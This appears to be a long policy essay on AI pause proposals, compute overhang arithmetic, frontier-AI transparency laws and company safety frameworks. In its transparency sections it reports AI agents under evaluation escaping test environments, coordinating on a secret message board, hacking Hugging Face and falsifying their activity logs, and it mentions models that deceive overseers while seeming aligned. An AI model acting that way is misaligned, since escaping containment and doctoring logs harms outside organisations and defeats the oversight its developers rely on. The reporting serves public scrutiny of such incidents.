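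- Safety researchers would need official approval, companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and enforcement would get harder as chips got cheaper and smaller.
- The decision to end the pause would become a partisan fight. Countries inside the pause would quarrel over it, perhaps violently, and might be tempted to attack countries outside it. Progress abroad would set a deadline, which would make a gradual ending difficult.

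Belrose added that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because a world authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Alexander found this worry silly. In his view, the usual problem with global treaties is that countries do not sign them or that the treaties do not work.

### What supporters of a pause replied

Several commenters attacked her optimism about training. They argued that a model that behaves well under training may have good aims or may have learned to please the people who control it, and that researchers had no reliable way to tell which. Training could also strengthen the abilities a treacherous model would need, such as planning and acquiring resources, because these help with many tasks that developers reward. Alexander recorded the dispute as unresolved.

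Another critic accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, because the pause was only meant as a stop-gap until there was a treaty. She answered that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee the treaty, and asked whether the pause would be worse than nothing if no treaty followed. Her question was fair, and it also applies to the letter, whose signatories relied on governments to step in if the companies refused.

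Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, rejected an assumption behind most of Belrose's predictions. She worried that careless developers would gain on careful ones, but he thought it made almost no difference which of them reached AGI first. He argued that a careful company might avoid destroying the world with its own system but could not safely use that system to stop the next company from doing so, and would therefore do just as much good by closing. Bensinger wanted a pause of several decades and considered a short voluntary one a small step in the right direction. He also thought that if AGI was three years away, researchers would fail to solve alignment in time whether or not progress came in sudden jumps.

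Another supporter of strict regulation replied with a hypothetical case in which three years of steady progress give a 50 percent chance of keeping AI under control, while a two-year pause followed by 18 hectic months gives 10 percent. The pause adds six months of life, which is not nearly worth the lower chance of control unless one is already almost certain of disaster.

Elmore argued against waiting to pause until AI is nearly dangerous, because nobody knows where that point is and a pause with superintelligence one step away would be very fragile. She added that nobody knows how long a campaign will take to succeed, so it cannot aim for a particular month. She wanted companies to have to prove their systems safe, instead of leaving everyone else to prove them dangerous. She conceded that a compute overhang could, in principle, make a pause too dangerous to attempt. To address this, she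 proposed raising the permitted amount of computing power in scheduled steps, and possibly controlling chip production as well.

Manheim thought the two sides differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly would change their minds given evidence that particular systems were safe. If so, the argument depends heavily on two factual questions.

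### Does safety research need frontier models?

Suppose safety research advances one unit a month while researchers keep getting better models, and r units a month while a pause confines them to old ones. If dangerous AI is D months of ordinary progress away, then without a pause researchers gain D units before it arrives. With a pause of T months followed by ordinary progress, they gain D + rT units.

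They end up with more whenever r is above zero. Belrose's point about feedback therefore makes a pause less valuable, but cannot by itself make one harmful. A pause does harm only if r is negative, as it would be if researchers spent the time convincing each other of false theories, or if progress after the pause is faster than it would have been. If r is a quarter, for example, a 24-month pause adds six units, so it does net harm only if it shortens the climb afterwards by more than six months.

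Nobody has measured r. The years before 2020 are weak evidence, because researchers had no capable model to study then, whereas in a 2023 pause they would have had GPT-4. Alexander asked a few alignment researchers, who said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Their answers are weak evidence too, though they fit the fact that companies were releasing models faster than anyone could explain how they worked. The rate would probably start high and fall as researchers used up the easier questions, which is a reason to prefer a short pause to a long one.

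The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times more good once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems itself, and he would rather have an international pause in two years than now. The experiment in which AI agents beat experienced researchers at reducing ten known faults suggests that AI is already capable enough to help with at least some safety work. Davidson still takes Elmore's concern seriously, because arguing over the best month may reduce the chance of getting any pause.

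### What a two-year cap would store up

The other factual question is how far AI would jump when a pause ended, and current growth rates give a rough answer. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If sales grow steadily, the total stock of chips grows at the same rate.

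Training methods and data also improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. The rate is very uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, for how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached.

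Researchers combine the two kinds of growth into *effective compute*, the size of a training run multiplied by the gain from better methods. Over two years, chips allow runs 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as large, and better methods make each calculation 10 × 10 = 100 times as productive. If the largest run on the first day of the cap counts as 1, effective compute without a cap reaches 6.25 × 100 = 625.

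Suppose that governments cap the size of training runs for two years. Developers cannot use more computing power, but they can apply every new method within the cap, so effective compute still rises to 100. When the cap ends, they add the extra chips and effective compute jumps to 625, the level it would have reached anyway. Progress from 100 to 625 ordinarily takes about seven months, so the two-year cap delays any level of capability by seven months at most. It does not delay levels above 625 at all, and those seven months of progress happen all at once, in the first large training run after the cap ends.

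Other restrictions give different results. In this table, "half-speed research" means methods improve tenfold over the whole two years. The lasting delay is calculated assuming that normal growth then resumes.

| Restriction for two years | Effective compute just before release | Just after release | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 625 | None |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 100 | 625 | None |
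| Ban on any more capable model | 1 | 625 | None |
| Cap, with chip output frozen at today's rate | 100 | 283 | 3 months |
| Cap, with no new chips | 100 | 100 | 7 months |
| Cap, with half-speed research | 10 | 63 | 9 months |
| Cap, with no new chips and half-speed research | 10 | 10 | 15 months |

Limiting chips shrinks the jump. Stopping chip production removes it, but holding production at today's rate does not, because factories would keep adding to the stock. At present growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips equals only about 13 months of current sales, so two more years of sales at the current rate would nearly triple it.

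Limiting research on methods leaves the size of the jump unchanged, at a factor of 6.25, but makes it start and end lower, so the world reaches every level later. A government that cared only about sudden jumps would therefore concentrate on chips, while one that wanted more time would also need to restrict research, which is much harder to police and might hold back safety research.

The third row of the table covers the other reading of the 2023 letter, in which "more powerful" refers to what a model can do. Under this reading, developers could not use their better methods or their new chips during the pause, and would start using both at once when it ended. At today's rates, the resulting jump would be fivefold after a six-month pause and the full 625-fold after two years.

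The same ban would give people much more time if danger lay close to the current frontier. It would delay a model at level 2 by about 21 months but would not delay a model at level 1,000 at all. The predictions that divided the forum therefore matter. Bensinger, who thought one of the next few generations might be fatal, had reason to value nearly any stop. Belrose expected trouble mainly from jumps, and so had reason to fear a stop that ended abruptly.

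The numbers are sensitive to the growth rates. If methods improve by only a factor of 3 a year, the capped developers fall further behind and the jump at release equals 11 months of ordinary progress. At a factor of 50, it equals 5 months. The leading companies are also adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, by about a factor of 4 a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If they kept that up during a cap, the jump in effective compute would be 16 instead of 6.25, or about nine months of ordinary progress. All these jumps are larger than the one in Belrose's essay, which would be a factor of about 1.7 over two years. She considered only improvement in chips for a fixed amount of money, but companies have also been spending more every year.

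The calculation also treats chips and methods as independent, which Ho gives reasons to doubt. Some methods help more in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the design behind today's language models was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A cap might therefore slow the discovery of such methods, because researchers could not test them at full size. It might also hide some of their value until the cap was lifted, which would make the jump bigger than the table suggests.

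The effect of a cap also depends on what companies expect to follow it. They have good reason to keep buying chips and preparing data if they know the cap will end after two years, but much less if they do not know whether they will ever be allowed a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that had stopped building could not scale up as soon as the cap was lifted.

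Elmore's scheduled steps would spread the jump out. Belrose's answer was that the permitted computing power would still have to rise faster than it would have without a pause if it was ever to catch up with the chips. This is correct, but a government does not have to let it catch up. The overhang is a strong objection to a fixed-term cap that leaves chip production alone and ends all at once. It is much weaker against a cap that comes with limits on chips, or one that rises slowly and stays below what the chips would allow. Those versions require more control over industry and more cooperation between countries, so Belrose's doubts about what governments would do apply to them.

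### The pause that did not happen

The companies did not pause. In 2023, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold, more than twice the current rate of growth, as companies rushed to buy hardware after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates that training Grok 4, a later model, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

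On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence warning (Goudarzi, 2023). It stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the March letter, it contained no request to stop training or to publish anything.

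The dispute over overhang continued. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a later rebuttal of a critic of pausing, lists Leicht's reasons for thinking AI development is going fairly well. One is that there is very little overhang at present, because companies are using their chips about as fast as they can get them. Leicht also expected any pause that politicians passed to be a unilateral, second-best version that would be worse than nothing, which is close to what Belrose predicted in 2023.

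## 2024 to 2026: transparency becomes a programme of its own, and then law

The open letter of March 2023 called for both a pause and better conduct. In 2024 a separate campaign, which began among AI company staff, took up the call for better conduct but not the pause. By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had adopted disclosure laws.

### Staff ask for the right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

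The signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and limits of their systems, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws are of limited help because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories broke no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

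- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no punishing critics by withholding money they have already earned
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- freedom to raise concerns in public as well, provided that staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

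The point about money referred to OpenAI, which Vox had reported in May could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. The signatories also conceded that staff should try the anonymous process first wherever an adequate one exists.

They listed human extinction among the possible dangers, but none of their four principles would have required a company to slow development or delay its next model.

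### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and now led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed, and they still did. They agreed on four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

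- When a company first sees a major new capability in a model, it tells the public that the capability exists, without saying how it got there. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the company's name out of it.
- Companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- Companies publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing a model will follow those principles or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They may black out sensitive parts, and no regulator has to approve the document.
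- The law protects whistleblowers, starting from the wording in the final version of SB 1047.

Ball and Kokotajlo said they agreed because they were both uncertain how AI would develop over the next decade. Forecasts ranged from a change like the invention of word processing to machines more capable than people. They argued that a badly informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass laws it needed.

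People who disagree about restricting AI can still want the same evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that leaving dangerous AI unrestricted does society 100 units of harm, and restricting harmless AI does 40. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 70 percent will favour restriction, with an expected harm from being wrong of 0.3 × 40 = 12 units. Someone who puts it at 10 percent will oppose restriction, with an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Conclusive evidence before the decision would prevent these expected harms, so the two people value it almost equally. It is worth much less to people who already feel sure. For someone at 99 percent, it would prevent only 0.4 units of expected harm, which may be why Yudkowsky has so little interest in disclosure.

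The evidence has this value only if it arrives in time and somebody acts on it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives a more pessimistic reason for the coalition: if capabilities advance very fast, transparency may be the only way outsiders can know whether companies are responding adequately.

The request about new capabilities is the most awkward of the four because rivals would learn of them too, and knowing who is ahead can make a close race more dangerous. Leaving out the company's name would only partly help, because the field has so few leaders that competitors could often guess it. Even if they couldn't, they would benefit from knowing that something is possible.

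### California: SB 53

SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have prohibited some releases. After vetoing it, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, then wrote a narrower bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a way to encourage innovation as well as protect the public.

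The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what it does about models that get round oversight inside the company.
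- When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
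- No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A separate California law already required developers to publish documentation about training data. Ines, the magazine editor who wanted openness without slowing AI development, would therefore have found most of her bill in law by January 2026, at least in outline.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

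New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of nine sets of rules, notes that, unlike California's law, New York's allows only 72 hours for incident reports and contains no whistleblower protections.

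The most contested question in these states has been whether outsiders must check what companies publish. Early versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois kept such a requirement in SB 315, a similar law it approved in 2026.

The EU AI Act is broader, covering any general-purpose model on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSIS, the European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the American ones cover only catastrophes. Most large developers follow the Act by signing a code of practice, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's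 AI Office. The public gets a summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety documents if publishing them would help reduce the risk.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
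| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summary of training data; some safety summaries |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
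| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Congress had not done so by the autumn.

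The European Commission may soon use its new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests. If they are right, the strictest of these laws has the same weakness as California's, because it applies to a model only after the company puts it on the market.

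### How close the laws come to limiting speed

SB 53 does not require companies to wait before releasing a model. A company may publish its report on the day of release, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot order it to stop. A company could release a stronger model every week as long as it published a report for each one. The RAISE Act also leaves the timing of releases to the company.

SB 53 can slow AI development in one indirect way. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so if the framework includes a promise to stop training under certain conditions, the state can enforce it. But the company writes that promise and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

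The European rules come closest to slowing development. Signatories of the code commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. If the Commission used that power often, it would delay products. But the power applies to one model at a time, so a company with ten acceptable models could release them as fast as it liked.

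### Does disclosure reduce risk?

Supporters expect that with disclosure, outsiders will find mistakes, companies will lose by hiding problems, governments will learn when to act, and staff will report what the official documents leave out. A good test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

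METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and another outside group, Redwood Research, investigated the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A published safety framework could not have revealed this. The investigators needed access to OpenAI's records, and by then the attack was over. Ball and Kokotajlo had compared publishing a model's principles to publishing software code so that more people can spot the bugs. Publication can help readers find flaws in the principles themselves, but it does little to expose a fault in a test environment that only the company can see.

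It is less clear that companies lose much by hiding problems. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, and only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can receive one, so the fine is at most about 18 hours' revenue. The European maximum is much larger, at $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

Published promises also create legal risk, because courts can hold companies to them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. Without those public assurances, the state would have had much less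 to call misleading. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The third expectation, that governments will learn when to act, was met least well. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, which is unsurprising given the law's definitions. An incident counts if it kills or injures someone in specified ways, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state evidently did not read this last description as covering falsified logs in a test of hacking skill, but one could argue that it does, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception.

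So the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to a law it had once opposed. Its proposal covered only conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That closely fits the Hugging Face case but might not cover the next incident.

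The evidence the law produces may also describe models that the companies have already replaced. The Office of Emergency Services need not publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027, 15 months after Newsom signed the law. At the growth rates used earlier for the two-year cap, effective compute grows by a factor of about 56 in that time.

SB 53 gives staff some of what the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and pass the complaints to its directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

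But the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer who works on advertising and finds a falsified safety test would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects only reports of lawbreaking, the limitation the letter had complained about. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist after every official channel has failed. The Attorney General does not have to publish a first summary of staff reports until January 2027, so nobody outside government can yet say whether people are using the law.

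### Company promises to pause

The frameworks that SB 53 makes compulsory started as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 leading AI companies promised to write their own. Such a framework contains a conditional pause if it requires the company to stop when a model's danger passes a set level before its safeguards reach theirs, and to wait until they do. The company could measure danger by how much the model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and safeguards by the share of harmful requests they block.

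Anthropic's policy has changed a great deal:

- The 2023 version sorted models into safety levels, modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures for that level could handle.
- In October 2024 Anthropic reorganised the policy around specific dangerous capabilities, each with safeguards that had to be ready.
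- In May 2025, days before releasing its first model under the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to leave out some threats from insiders.
- In February 2026 it gave up the promise to stop on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

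The company's explanation was that the world would not be safer if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on. Whether or not that is right, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with a promise to report when its models were far more capable than in 2023. Outsiders cannot rely much on a conditional pause that the company can cancel as the condition comes closer to being met.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, measures how much companies commit to in such documents. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These results date from 2025, so Anthropic's score is for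 the version of its framework from before it dropped its pause commitment.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best score any company achieved, averaged over the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. This weakens the argument that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The biggest gap is in governance, where companies could adopt practices from other industries, such as appointing a senior risk officer, for which the median score was zero.

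The most damaging result for conditional pauses is that every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Several also judged their own risk against competitors' risk, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

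The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good. They also acknowledge that another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore means that an outsider reading the document could predict or check rather little of what the company would do in an emergency, not that the company is 34 percent safe.

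### What companies disclose about their models

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the source of their training data to how people use the finished model. Each yes earns one point. In the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues examined 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

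Some of the fall occurred because the researchers replaced some questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that public pressure makes companies steadily more open. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five large American companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

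IBM tops the index but does not build the most capable models, so its example offers little evidence of how much openness would disadvantage a company competing to build them.

### Objections to relying on transparency

A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help somebody defeat them, and an account of its training could help a rival copy it. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and assessments of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law.

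This meets most of the objection, but the public will see only anonymous, aggregated figures on incidents, which may not be enough for an outside researcher to work out what went wrong. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for going much further. The essayist, who had just helped to run a long public assessment of loss-of-control risk, thinks full openness about research would make it far simpler to choose rules and enforce them. The obvious reason for caution is the calculation in the Plan A essay, in which full publication greatly increased what secret projects could achieve.

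Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that controlling catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 requires developers to disclose what they intend to do. The law's defenders say its limited scope is deliberate. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a law that produces information can help legislators write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* likewise describes the law as building the information infrastructure for future policy.

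The Stanford criticism is stronger than this reply allows, because the law may also reward vagueness. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop training at a precise threshold, but it can hardly break a promise to act "as appropriate". The SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. California could reduce the problem by requiring measurable thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) think the level of detail in frameworks is one of the choices that will shape the law for years.

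Walter, the oncologist, would object to the paperwork itself. The revenue threshold partly addresses his objection by exempting small companies from most of the duties. But Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups say such thresholds don't free them from the costs.

**Companies choose what to reveal.** OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. According to the essay on research transparency, evaluators working with other companies have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

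Even a government can struggle to get information from an AI company. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The natural remedy is a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill, such as the compulsory outside evaluation in Illinois or the embedded evaluators that AI company staff asked for in 2026.

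A transparency law can become a substitute for restraint, because legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with AI and companies can point to the law when someone proposes a stricter one. California gives some support to this worry. SB 1047, which included audits, a shutdown requirement and limits on release, failed, while a disclosure bill passed. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the laws that succeeded mirrored what companies already did. Wiener now thinks SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have brought state policy forward by about two years.

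SB 53 probably did not displace a stricter law, though. Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the likely alternative was no law. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they had no regrets, and Khanna wants the federal government to regulate instead.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* predicts the opposite, that disclosure will show policymakers whether they need to go further. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's account of the attack led to a legislative hearing, an investigation and a lawsuit. On 3 September, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for AI development to slow down. This is evidence that information can produce demands for restraint, but OpenAI released this information voluntarily, after the harm, and could have disclosed less.

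## 2024 to 2026: would a slowdown hand the lead to less careful developers?

The usual reply to such demands is that other developers would carry on regardless. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument has four premises:

- Rivals would not slow down too.
- They are close enough to overtake.
- They are less careful than the developers they would overtake.
- The outcome depends on who is in front.

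The argument depends on all four premises. A leader with a long head start can slow down for a while without losing its lead, and if its rivals are equally careful, the world loses little when they overtake it. Bensinger rejected the last premise in 2023 because he expected neither careful nor careless developers to be able to control what they built.

### From an essay to American policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. He thought a lead of a year or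 two in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He also thought a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, because its robot police would never join a coup.

Chinese models were then well behind, and one had only just matched GPT-4, more than a year after its release. But Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing methods from poorly guarded American laboratories. He considered a treaty fanciful. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. With AI, he thought, a few months of cheating might be enough to gain one.

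Others soon used the same reasoning. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

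American policy in 2026 has been less consistent than Aschenbrenner hoped. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, rates them higher on computing and energy than on politics, and says that he did not expect looser export controls, among other things. The government has also held back a leading American company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

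That same month the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, while officials in Washington were still debating how to release Anthropic's newer models. Tests the following month put GLM-5.2 some way further behind than this, so its release was weaker evidence than it first seemed for the critics' prediction that a slowdown would let rivals catch up. A company ordered to stop selling a model can also keep training its next one.

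### How close the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the difference roughly indicates how far apart the two countries are in AI.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Fable 5.1's successor led with 368.

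The gap had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day each day until a follower releases something better, so its size depends on when it is measured. Three earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, started 71, 130 and 95 days behind, with no steady trend. Amazon's Ergo, an American model whose weights came out on 1 December, started 175 days behind, so the best American open-weight developer is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

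Government testers and independent researchers have made other estimates, several of them for hacking skill:

| Source and date | Model and skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general | 4 |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 |
| The same | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
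| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

CAISI is the US government's testing centre for AI, AISI is its British counterpart, and Barry works at Epoch AI. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Barry's later figure suggests that it may have widened somewhat since, though Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

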